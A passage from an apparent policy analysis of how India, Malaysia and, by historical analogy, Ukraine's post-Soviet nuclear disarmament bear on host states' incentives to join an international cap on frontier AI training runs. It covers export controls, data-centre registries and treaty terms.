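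The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has made similar points. In September he told a meeting of developing countries that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026)). In December he called national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial (Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026)).

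None of these statements accepts or rejects a cap, a registry or a pause. India's 2025 national AI guidelines show its leanings more clearly, because they list "innovation over restraint" among their principles. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say that India is not yet advancing the frontier of AI, so wider use of AI and its consequences are more immediate concerns than a slowdown. India would therefore lose little from a cap today, but it would worry that the cap might keep it behind permanently. It raised a similar concern about nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

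### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its cut-off date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the states with weapons promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other country could join only by agreeing not to have nuclear weapons, which these five were allowed to keep.

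India called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory. It had argued in 1965 for a treaty that would also restrain the nuclear powers, but the final text set no deadline for them to disarm and did not require inspections of their weapons programmes. India also had security reasons for refusing to sign, since China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964.

### From the first test to the export waiver

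In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States later stopped supplying fuel to the Tarapur power station, although it had agreed in 1963 to supply it for 30 years. In 1992 the Suppliers Group barred most nuclear sales to countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, which India would not do.

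India tested five more devices in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power. The United States cut off most aid, arms sales and official credit, and opposed World Bank loans except those for basic human needs. Japan froze new loans. These measures did limited damage. The State Bank of India raised $4.2 billion from Indians living abroad that summer, and economic growth stayed around 6%. The United States began easing its sanctions within months and lifted most of the rest in 2001.

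In July 2005 George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a deal. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, tighten its export controls and continue a voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing. The United States would change its law and persuade other nuclear exporters to make an exception for India. India had 22 reactors in operation or under construction, and it put 14 of them on the civilian list.

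The deal nearly brought down Singh's government, which survived a confidence vote in July 2008 by 275 to 256. The IAEA's board approved the inspection arrangement in August, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, waived its rule for India in September. India and the United States signed their cooperation agreement in October. India could now buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons.

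### What the exception was worth

Imported fuel quickly helped Indian reactors produce more power. They had run at about half their capacity in 2008–09, largely because uranium was short. Four years later they ran at about 80%.

By then India had spent 34 years with very little nuclear trade. In the 1980s it planned to have 10 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it ended up with less than 3. Engineering problems and a shortage of money were partly responsible, but the export rules made both harder to solve. South Korea, which ratified the treaty in 1975, now gets about 30% of its electricity from reactors, compared with about 3% in India. South Korea also exports reactors, including to the UAE.

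The exception was also incomplete. India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but China has opposed its membership on the grounds that India has not signed the treaty, so India follows export rules that it has no vote on. No American company has yet built a reactor in India under the 2008 agreement. A 2010 law deterred them by exposing suppliers to claims after an accident, and Parliament did not replace it until December 2025. The New Indian Express reports that Andhra Pradesh, where Google is building a data centre, is still planning its six 1.2-gigawatt nuclear plants.

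### The argument for waiting

An Indian official could use this record to argue against signing a training limit early. India refused second-class status in 1968, endured the penalties and grew until the great powers found it more useful as a partner than as an outcast. Its economy is still growing faster than most, so it may be worth more to a coalition in five years than it is today. A country can usually join an agreement later, but a member of the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would have to surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving. India would also be very hard to replace in a middle-power coalition that needed a fifth of the world's population.

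India's experience is weaker evidence for staying outside a treaty than it seems. Pakistan and Israel also stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither got a waiver, although Pakistan asked Washington for a similar deal. India got one mainly because the United States wanted a strong partner in Asia as China rose. If Washington and Beijing led a training limit together, neither could grant India an exception without the other's consent, and China has been blocking India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group for a decade.

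By staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, India also kept the right to build a nuclear bomb, and it had the scientists, a reactor and the plutonium to do so within six years. Refusing a training limit would preserve its right to train frontier models, but it doesn't yet have the chips to train them.

### Why waiting would cost more this time

After 1974 India could continue its nuclear programme alone, though slowly, because its engineers had learned to build reactors that ran on the country's own natural uranium. It has no such fallback for AI chips. Its first large chip factory, in Gujarat, will use the 28-nanometre process, which the industry introduced around 2011, and older ones. Chips made there could not replace Nvidia's and Google's if India lost access to them.

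Foreign control weakens India further. Under the tax law, Indian-registered companies hold the machines, and Indian courts can order those companies to open their records or keep a service running. But where the operator is a subsidiary, its foreign parent still controls the software, staff and customers. As in the Gulf, the United States could therefore enforce a limit through its own companies whether or not India had signed. The 1998 sanctions fell mostly on government finance, and India could raise money elsewhere. A cut-off in chips, by contrast, would directly affect the companies that are supposed to build its data centres.

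Delay would also hurt India more than it did with reactors because, as in the Saudi case, chips become outdated much faster. Suppose a cap lasts five years, as Finke proposes, and outsiders get no new chips. A country that joined one year late would have four years of benefits instead of five, so its terms would have to be 25% better for it to break even. After two years they would have to be 67% better, and after three years 150%. If outsiders could still buy chips, India would lose very little by waiting, and waiting would probably be its best policy.

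India would therefore probably hold out during the negotiations but sign before a coalition that included the United States cut off India's chip supplies. It would respond similarly to Belfield's treaty, which makes chip imports conditional on certified regulation. If the United States opposed a limit, India would have little reason to risk those supplies by joining one.

### Terms that would answer India's objections

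An equal cap would answer India's oldest objection if it applied to American and Chinese developers and made no exception for a joint project among allies. But if American and Chinese companies could go on selling existing models far above the cap while nobody else could train an equivalent, the agreement's signing date would work much like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date of 1 January 1967. A cap set just above the largest existing models would avoid this, because Indian developers could still catch up. India would then object each time the coalition wanted to lower the cap to keep pace with better training methods.

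Guaranteed access to the best models would make a lower cap easier to accept and respond to Jaishankar's warning about new divides. After its experience with Tarapur, India will want more than a promise of supply, especially since American export controls have already interrupted access to two of Anthropic's models. In the nuclear deal, the United States agreed to support an Indian reserve of fuel in case deliveries stopped. The equivalent for AI would be to keep copies of the models in a secure Indian data centre, where local operators could run but not alter them and no single government could switch them off. Developers would resist this because it would give thieves another target.

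Giving India a vote on thresholds would address its complaint about who writes the rules. Adding it to the Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would give it a veto over every reduction in the cap, because that council decides by consensus. A seven-member council that needed only five votes would give India a say without letting it block a decision alone. India would probably prefer the UN, but a forum that needs agreement among more than 190 countries would be slow to lower a limit after a sudden advance in training methods.

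Money could also help, as it did when India joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, but it would not resolve the complaints about status and voting.

If the treaty's terms fell short, India might still limit its training runs without signing. It has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, although it never signed the treaty that bans such tests. It could similarly pledge to keep training runs below the cap and open its civilian data centres to inspectors while keeping military ones closed. As long as American companies control most of the advanced chips in India, such a pledge would be nearly as useful to the coalition as a signature. It would be much less useful if India gained its own supply of chips, because India could then withdraw the pledge and start a large run without anyone else's permission.

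## Malaysia: a host that serves both American and Chinese companies

Unlike India, where most large AI sites are still only planned, Malaysia already has a busy data-centre industry. Most of it is in Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore, and Chinese companies are among its biggest customers. If only the United States or only China backed a training limit, Malaysia would still have customers from the other country.

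### How Johor grew

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were straining its land, water and electricity. By the time it resumed approvals in 2022, many developers had moved to Johor. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts Johor's gain at $35 billion and lists Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba among the investors. Johor therefore has much of its data centre industry because Singapore imposed a limit alone.

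By mid-2026 Johor had 1,110 megawatts of data-centre capacity in operation, 602 under construction and 2,486 in announced plans, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield cited in 虎嗅网's *再过半年，东南亚最大的机房群就不在新加坡了* (2026). Land in Johor costs a twentieth to a fiftieth of the Singapore price, and electricity about half. Developers had added 212 megawatts in six months, yet only 0.7% of capacity was vacant, so an owner who lost a training customer might find another tenant fairly quickly.

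Ownership of Malaysia's data centres is mixed. DayOne, a Singapore company that the Chinese operator GDS spun off, has raised 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion) for its Johor sites, according to *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026). Bridge Data Centres also has Chinese origins, but the American investment firm Bain Capital backs it. Other owners include Japan's NTT, China's ZDATA and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

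Data centres now matter to Malaysia's whole economy. They accounted for 44% of all the investment the country approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021 (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

### How much Chinese companies rent

Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose who uses them, so there is no official figure for the Chinese share. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. If all of that half powered AI chips, the earlier ratio of one H100-equivalent per kilowatt would put it at 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40% of the computing power in China. The real number must be well below that, because data centres also run shopping sites, payment systems and other ordinary software.

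Some of the Chinese work is training. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), describes Chinese companies using data centres in Malaysia and Thailand to train models on advanced chips. The Chinese customer's name may not appear on the lease. According to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, so the arrangement involved firms from Malaysia, Singapore and China as well as the American chip maker.

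Nvidia itself requires its cloud partners to give it some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49% of their services. It therefore probably knows more than the Malaysian government about who uses its partners' chips in Johor.

### American concern about chip diversion

The US government complains that companies import chips into Malaysia legally and then smuggle them into China. It also objects to Chinese companies remotely using chips that stay in Malaysia, which American rules had largely allowed. In November 2026 it put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist over suspected smuggling and issued a rule, in force since 19 November, that deals with both problems.

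*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule's two main parts. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States. They also need one for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese parent. Data centres that already provided such computing power to these companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

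The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. For H100s working on 16-bit values, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and just over a year to reach 10²⁵. Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese developer could not avoid the threshold by spreading a run across several connected sites. Unless the US government grants licences, the rule therefore effectively caps Chinese frontier training in Malaysia, and does so more strictly than most of the draft treaties would for all countries.

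In one respect it goes further than a training cap, because it also restricts inference. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reported an exception for the recommendation systems that shops and social media use. But if a Chinese company wanted 10,000 chips in Johor to run a chatbot, the data centre would need a licence.

On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said there was no credible evidence against Speedmatrix. Eight days later he said that data centres should comply with the new American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The News International reported that the government has since told the operators of all 117 approved projects not to do business with the blacklisted firms.

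Lenders had reacted before Washington published the rule. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled, and one said that no lender would lend to a company once the United States opened an investigation into it. YTL's power company, which owns its data centres, lost an eighth of its market value in a week.

### The 2025 permit rule

Since July 2025, American AI chips have needed a permit to leave Malaysia. The Malaysian government introduced the rule after allegations that smugglers were sending chips through the country to China. The rule addresses only the first of Washington's complaints, because a chip that stays in Johor doesn't need a permit even if a customer in Beijing is using it.

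Importers do not need a licence, so customs officers may learn of a shipment of chips only when its owner asks permission to export it, which a smuggler would not do. For this reason, Malaysia had to ask Washington for the names of importers, and officials are now reviewing past shipments to see whether any of the chips have left the country.

Malaysia may pass a stronger law. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported on 12 November that the government was considering powers to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips. If parliament passed such a law, Malaysia would have most of what a compute registry needs, but it would still have to decide which other governments could see the records.

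### The October 2025 trade agreement

Trump and the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia agreed to cooperate in controlling sensitive technology, to align with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. Another clause would require it to adopt measures similar in effect to certain American trade restrictions. Malaysian ministers told critics that this clause applied only where the two countries shared a security concern.

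It is doubtful whether these provisions bind Malaysia now. The agreement could take effect only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement was meant to soften, which removed much of Malaysia's reason for accepting its terms. On 1 December Anwar told parliament that American conditions on chips were "subject to the existing agreements", but did not name the agreements, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

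He also described Malaysia as still negotiating over the conditions and said how far it would go. If the alignment clause were in force and Malaysia took it literally, Malaysia would have little left to negotiate. A coalition should therefore not count on the trade agreement to bring Malaysia into a training limit. The export licences give Malaysia a much stronger reason to cooperate, and they don't depend on the agreement.

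### Limits on power and water

Some limits on Johor's data centres are unrelated to the United States. In late 2025 the state banned two types of data centre that can need up to 50 million litres of water a day. New projects must show where their electricity will come from, and increasingly must use renewable energy to get approval. In February 2026 residents of southern Johor held the country's first protests against a data centre.

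Pressure on the grid will probably grow. *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026) includes a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that data centres could account for about 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035. The national utility has approved connections for 8.3 gigawatts of data centres, but they were drawing only about 1 gigawatt in 2026. Officials could slow the industry by delaying the remaining connections.

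These rules slow the growth of computing capacity without affecting how anyone uses it. A company could still train a model of any size at a site with recycled water and solar power. But the rules show that Malaysian governments will turn away investment when voters object, and they give inspectors a useful record of where large sites are and how much power each can draw.

| Measure | What it covers | What it resembles |
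|---|---|---|
| Malaysian export permits | American AI chips leaving the country | A registry of departures |
| US export licences | New chips for companies without an American parent | A registry of arrivals, kept in Washington |
| US threshold for Chinese customers | More than about 760 H100-equivalents per data centre | A cap that applies to one group of customers |
| Nvidia's contracts | Customer details and the Chinese share of business | A private registry with a quota |
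| Johor's water and power rules | The design and location of new sites | A limit on growth, though not on training |
| Proposed monitoring law | Chip use inside data centres | A full registry |

Malaysia accepted the permits and the American rule largely because it needed to keep its supply of chips and its other trade with the United States. The News International puts the semiconductor trade between the two countries at 233 billion ringgit. The permits also do Malaysia very little harm, because a data centre that intends to keep its chips does not need one. The rule on Chinese customers does far more. On 6 December The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reported that Anwar had told two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the damage, which could affect tens of thousands of jobs.

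### Anwar's account of non-alignment

Anwar denies that Malaysia is leaning towards either side. He said in an interview that good relations with China did not prevent Malaysia from working with the United States, although he generally found Beijing easier to deal with. He also said that China had not complained about Malaysia's technology arrangements with Washington (*US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties*, Reuters summary in The Straits Times, 2026).

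He distinguishes between a government's authority over its own companies and its authority over foreign ones. If the US government forbids an American company to export to China, Malaysia will respect that, because he regards it as a matter between the company and its government. But Malaysia will not let the US government decide whether Chinese companies may invest in Malaysia. He told parliament that if China imposed similar conditions on Chinese companies, that would be up to those companies.

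This principle is coherent and close to the nationality principle in international law, and it would suit a trading country that sells to both sides. It is also convenient because it lets Malaysia obey American rules without endorsing them. But Anwar's examples were mostly companies that make chips in Malaysia, and the principle is harder to apply to a data centre. When Alibaba rents Nvidia chips from a Malaysian landlord through a Singaporean cloud company, the United States claims authority over the chips and China claims authority over the customer. In practice Malaysia has deferred to the American claim, because the United States can block further chip shipments.

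Anwar has also said that foreign investors who ask the government to protect their supply chains will have to pay for it. "We are getting smart as a business," he said. A coalition that asked Malaysia to inspect data centres could expect to have to pay too.

### What Malaysia would gain by staying out

A simple model shows how Malaysia's choice depends on who leads the agreement. It assumes that Malaysian data centres earn 100 units a year, half from American customers and half from Chinese ones, and that a fifth of each half comes from frontier training. In reality, some customers come from neither country, and nobody has published training's share of revenue. The model also assumes that the United States and China each make their own companies obey any limit they support, wherever those companies operate, and that no other customers replace the lost business.

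| Who leads the limit | Income if Malaysia joins | Income if it stays out | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| China | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 80 | 80 | 0 |

If only one of the United States and China leads the limit, Malaysia can stay out and keep hosting frontier training by the other country's companies. If both lead it, their companies must stop training above the limit whether or not Malaysia signs, so Malaysia would keep almost none of that training by staying out.

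Penalties change the result most when the United States leads. If Washington cut off new chips and 15% of existing ones failed each year, as assumed earlier for a holdout, Malaysia's income would fall from 90 to about 77 after one year. That is less than the 80 it would earn as a member, and the gap would widen every year.

The opposite could happen if joining drove away all of Malaysia's Chinese customers, including those who only wanted inference. They might leave because a registry would report their activities to Washington, or because Beijing told them to. Malaysia's income as a member would then be 40. If it stayed out and its chips wore out at 15% a year, its income would take five years to fall that far, though Washington could shorten that time by ordering American companies to leave. Malaysia's decision would depend more on whether it could keep its other Chinese business than on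 the training it lost.

### An American-led limit

The November rule already puts much of that Chinese business at risk. A training cap would threaten less of it, since Chinese companies could still use large numbers of chips for inference. If Washington offered to relax the rule for hosts that enforced a cap, Malaysia might gain by joining. Washington would find that offer hard to make, because the rule is meant to hold back China's AI industry, which includes inference. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, also notes that American lawmakers want to add further export controls to the annual defence bill.

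Without such an offer, Malaysia would probably comply without signing. It would let Washington restrict American companies and chips, tell data centre operators to follow those restrictions, and decline to join an agreement directed against China. That would be enough for the coalition as long as nearly all advanced chips are American. If Chinese chips became plentiful, Malaysia could host Chinese training that Washington could not block by withholding export licences, and staying neutral would become much more profitable.

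### A Chinese-led limit

If China limited training and the United States did not, Malaysia would have little reason to join. Beijing could order Alibaba and Tencent to stop their large runs in Johor, and under Anwar's principle Malaysia would not object. American companies would carry on using American chips, and might take over the space the Chinese companies no longer needed. With almost no capacity standing empty, Malaysia could have as much business as before.

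China is Malaysia's largest trading partner and could respond by restricting trade or telling its companies to leave. Pulling them out would hurt those companies, which use Malaysian data centres partly because they cannot get enough advanced chips at home, and China would have to take that into account. Like the UAE, Malaysia could not order American companies to stop training without risking its chip supply.

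### A joint limit

A limit that both the United States and China backed would best suit Anwar's account of non-alignment, since Malaysia could sign without choosing a side. The principle that each government controls its own companies would cover nearly all the frontier training in the country. Inspection would also be less sensitive than in the UAE, because American and Chinese companies already work in the same small area of Johor and there is no American air base nearby.

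The main loophole would be companies that appear to be neither American nor Chinese. A developer could rent chips through a firm registered in Singapore or Malaysia, as Alibaba reportedly did through Speedmatrix. The American rule addresses this with a test based on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and it counts computing power the customer gets through third parties. A joint agreement would need the same test for both countries' companies, and Malaysia would have to make its data centres disclose their users. Lenders might welcome this disclosure, since they have been holding back for fear that a borrower's tenants will attract an American investigation.

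Malaysia would still bargain. It could ask the coalition to pay for inspectors and supply the import records Malaysia lacks, and it would want a guaranteed supply of chips. Unlike the Gulf states, it would want the coalition to divide new chips according to installed capacity, because about a quarter of the data centre capacity built or announced in Johor is already running.

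## Ukraine's inherited nuclear weapons: bargaining with equipment that others controlled

Malaysia can close a data centre in Johor, but it would struggle to use the chips inside without the foreign companies that supply and run them. Ukraine faced a far more dangerous version of this problem in December 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. Ukrainian troops soon guarded the weapons, but only Moscow could launch them. Over the next five years, Ukraine gave them up in return for reactor fuel, debt relief, money and written promises about its borders. Ukraine received the fuel and debt relief, but Russia broke its promises in 2014.

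### The arsenal and the launch codes

Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles, which could carry 1,240 warheads, and 44 bombers with hundreds of nuclear cruise missiles. These figures come from *The Trilateral Process* (2011) by Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the later negotiations. In total, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. It also had tactical weapons, for use on or near a battlefield. Pifer puts their number at about 2,500, while Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017) give 2,883 in *Interpreting the Bomb*.

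In December 1991 the former Soviet republics agreed that the Russian president would decide on any nuclear launch together with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In practice, President Boris Yeltsin and the commander of the joint forces held launch authority. Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip consulting the other three leaders in an emergency.

Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked specialists for a button that would block a launch from Ukrainian soil, but this proved infeasible. Instead he shared a spoken code with the general who commanded the missiles, and the general was not to obey Moscow without it. Budjeryn calls this procedural control because it relied entirely on the general's loyalty (reply to reviewers in Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025, *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*). Kravchuk could probably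 have prevented a launch but had no way to order one.

Ukraine's physical control was stronger than American officials realised. Until autumn 1993, they assumed that Russian soldiers guarded the stored warheads. Ukrainian officials then told them that the only Russian troops left in the country belonged to the Black Sea Fleet. Russian officers trusted their former colleagues to look after the weapons, but had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads.

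### Whether Ukraine could have taken control

Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to break the codes are fairly close. Time magazine reported during the dispute that the Russians expected it to take six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have gained complete operational control in 12 to 18 months. Pifer recalls that American officials at the time also believed Ukraine might have the technical ability. According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, no one denied Moscow's launch authority, but that describes who had control in the early 1990s, not whether Ukraine could have taken it.

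Keeping the weapons in working order would have been much harder. Soon after independence, Ukrainian officers and officials spent a day examining what an independent force would require. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire before 2000. Ukraine had no test site and no supply of tritium, a gas that boosts a nuclear explosion and decays over time. It mined uranium but could not enrich it. The officials expected building the missing industry to cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was shrinking fast. The government never published this review, possibly because publishing it would have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position.

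Ukraine depended on Russia to maintain 130 of the 176 missiles, which Russian factories had built. Russia also depended on Ukraine, because some of its own missiles came from Ukrainian factories and over 80% of the gas it sold to western and central Europe crossed Ukraine. Ukraine therefore had some leverage over Russia unrelated to the warheads.

In February 1993 the foreign ministry sent the country's leaders a comparison of the options, *Possible consequences of alternative approaches to implementation of Ukraine's nuclear policy* (1993). The ministry expected a nuclear Ukraine to have a strong position in negotiations and some deterrent against attack. But it considered sanctions highly probable and a full blockade possible, and warned that Russia would stop maintaining the warheads and supplying fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations.

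### Three years of bargaining

Ukraine's parliament declared in 1990 that the country would not have nuclear weapons. The 1986 Chornobyl reactor accident had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and politicians doubted that Ukraine could be fully independent while Moscow commanded missiles on its soil. The argument after 1991 was mostly about the terms on which Ukraine would give the weapons up.

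Ukraine gave up the tactical weapons first and got nothing for them at the time. In March 1992 Kravchuk halted the transfers, saying he had no proof that Russia was dismantling the weapons. The Americans hinted that aid depended on compliance. Russian officials threatened that weapons still in Ukraine "may be destroyed at their current locations", according to a document that Sinovets cites in the exchange with Pifer and Budjeryn. The transfers resumed within a month. In May Kravchuk told reporters in Washington that about half the weapons had been transferred, then corrected himself the next day, saying nearly all of them had. After that, Ukraine insisted on a say in what happened to the strategic weapons.

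Ukraine could not launch the nuclear missiles it had inherited, but it could bargain by holding up arms control steps that the United States wanted. START I, a 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic arms, could not take effect until Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, because Russia had made that a condition. Washington wanted START I in force so that it could move on to deeper cuts, and it wanted Ukraine's case settled before a 1995 conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

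Kyiv asked for a security guarantee, compensation for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling the missiles and bombers, and a say in how the weapons were destroyed. Washington at first refused to pay for dismantling until Ukraine's parliament had ratified the agreements, but relaxed this condition in June 1993. It also used access to its leaders as a reward. The National Security Archive's *Ukraine Chronology*, a US government record, notes that the prime minister, Leonid Kuchma, failed to get a meeting in Washington that spring. According to Euromaidan Press, Russia threatened to cut off oil and gas.

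After a deal between Ukraine and Russia collapsed in September 1993, the United States joined the talks more directly. In November, Ukraine's parliament approved START I but attached so many conditions that Washington and Moscow both rejected the conditional approval. One condition implied that Ukraine had to eliminate only 42% of the warheads. Pifer wondered whether parliament was deliberately taking a harder line to help the government bargain. Years later he asked a former senior official, who avoided the question.

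On 14 January 1994 Kravchuk, Yeltsin and Bill Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. The security promises followed in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December, which Britain also signed.

| What Ukraine wanted | What it got | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the uranium in the strategic warheads | Reactor fuel from Russia, starting with 100 tons of low-enriched uranium for at least 200 warheads | Russia delivered it, with minor delays |
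| Payment for the tactical weapons | $400–520 million off its energy debt to Russia | The two sides settled a last dispute in May 1996 |
| Help with dismantling | At least $175 million from the United States | Ukraine destroyed the last missile silo in 2001 |
| Proof of destruction | The right to monitor dismantling in Russia | Russia agreed in February 1994 |
| A security guarantee | Assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia | Russia violated them in 2014 and 2022 |

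The warheads and the fuel moved on matching monthly schedules, so neither side had to trust the other for long. When Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start, the United States advanced $60 million. The last warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996, a day before the deadline.

The presidents put the deadline and the debt relief in private letters. Kravchuk wanted to keep the deadline from parliament, and Russia feared that if the debt relief became public, other former Soviet republics would demand payment for their tactical weapons too. Saudi Arabia's nuclear agreement also has confidential letters. Belarus and Kazakhstan appear to have lost little by settling with Moscow sooner, because the Trilateral Statement promised them compensation for their uranium as well.

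### Assurances instead of guarantees

In Budapest the three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from using force or economic coercion against it, and to consult if anyone questioned these commitments. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Most of these promises repeated commitments from earlier agreements. The American secretary of state, James Baker, had accepted the idea in 1992 on condition that it created no new obligations.

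American lawyers chose "assurances" because "guarantee" suggested a duty to fight. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so the American negotiators had the other delegations confirm for the record that they understood it in the weaker sense. Pifer told Averre (2026), in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin*, that when the Ukrainians asked what the United States would do if Russia broke its word, the Americans said they would act but would not send troops. They never discussed in detail what that action would be.

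Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and its foreign minister declined to attend the planned consultation in Paris. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* points out that the memorandum set no consequences for a violation beyond an appeal to the Security Council, where the other three signatories each had a veto. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

The American assurance was worth more than the Russian one. CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* reports that by December 2024 the United States had given Ukraine well over $100 billion in military and financial aid, and describes this as consistent with what American officials had said in 1994. But the memorandum did not oblige Washington to give that much, or to keep giving aid.

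### A usable deterrent or an expensive liability

Some writers argue that Ukraine gave up a deterrent it could have kept. *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* uses American, British and German archives to dispute the view that Ukraine could not have operated the weapons and would have gained little security from them. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) says it was very much in Ukraine's interest to trade deteriorating warheads for fuel, debt relief and international standing. CISAC adds that trying to keep the weapons might have started a war in 1994, with no Western support for Ukraine, and that a Russian first strike could have destroyed most of the arsenal.

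According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Budjeryn said in a talk that Ukraine had inherited a large part of the Soviet deterrent but had neither operational control of it nor the nuclear industry to sustain it. She and Sinovets also found surprisingly little discussion in Kyiv of using the weapons to deter Russia. Ukrainian leaders mostly treated ownership as grounds for claiming compensation and security promises.

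The warheads' limited service life seriously weakens the argument that they would have prevented the later wars. Even one made in 1991 would have reached the end of its life by about 2006, eight years before Russia took Crimea. To deter Russia in 2014, Ukraine would have had to build an industry to replace its warheads while under sanctions. The 1994 deal was therefore a reasonable return for what Ukraine could actually keep. Its weak point was that it relied on Russia keeping its promise long after Ukraine had lost its bargaining power.

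Many people have drawn the simpler lesson that security comes from power rather than treaties. An opinion piece in The Japan Times (2025) argued this and added that for many countries power means nuclear weapons. Sinovets and Budjeryn report that 49.3% of Ukrainians wanted nuclear weapons again in late 2014, compared with a previous high of 33% in 1994. The shift may have been smaller, because Euromaidan Press cites a 1993 poll in which 45.3% already preferred nuclear status. Clinton said in 2023 that he regretted his part in the deal. On the deal's anniversary in December 2026, he wrote that Ukrainians had kept their word and had every right to expect the other signatories to do the same, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026).

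Kuchma, who signed the memorandum as president, told Averre that any new agreement must spell out exactly who does what and under what circumstances. Host states are likely to remember this when a coalition offers them protection in return for joining a training limit.

### Comparing warheads with AI chips

A host state has a stronger veto over its data centres than Kravchuk had over the missiles, because cutting the power stops a training run whoever gives the orders. But it is usually less able to run the equipment itself. Ukrainian crews manned the launch posts, whereas American companies operate much of the computing power in the Gulf. A host that seized the chips would not need the equivalent of launch codes, since ordinary AI chips run whatever software their operator loads. It would need skilled engineers, though, and the developer could probably delete its model before they got to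 it. If a coalition installed the remote switches that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows, the host would be much closer to Ukraine's position, guarding machines that others could disable.

Chips also lose their value sooner than warheads. At the 15% annual failure rate assumed earlier, half of a site's chips would have failed in a little over four years. Ukraine also built some of its own missiles and had something Russia needed in return, whereas none of the four hosts makes advanced AI chips.

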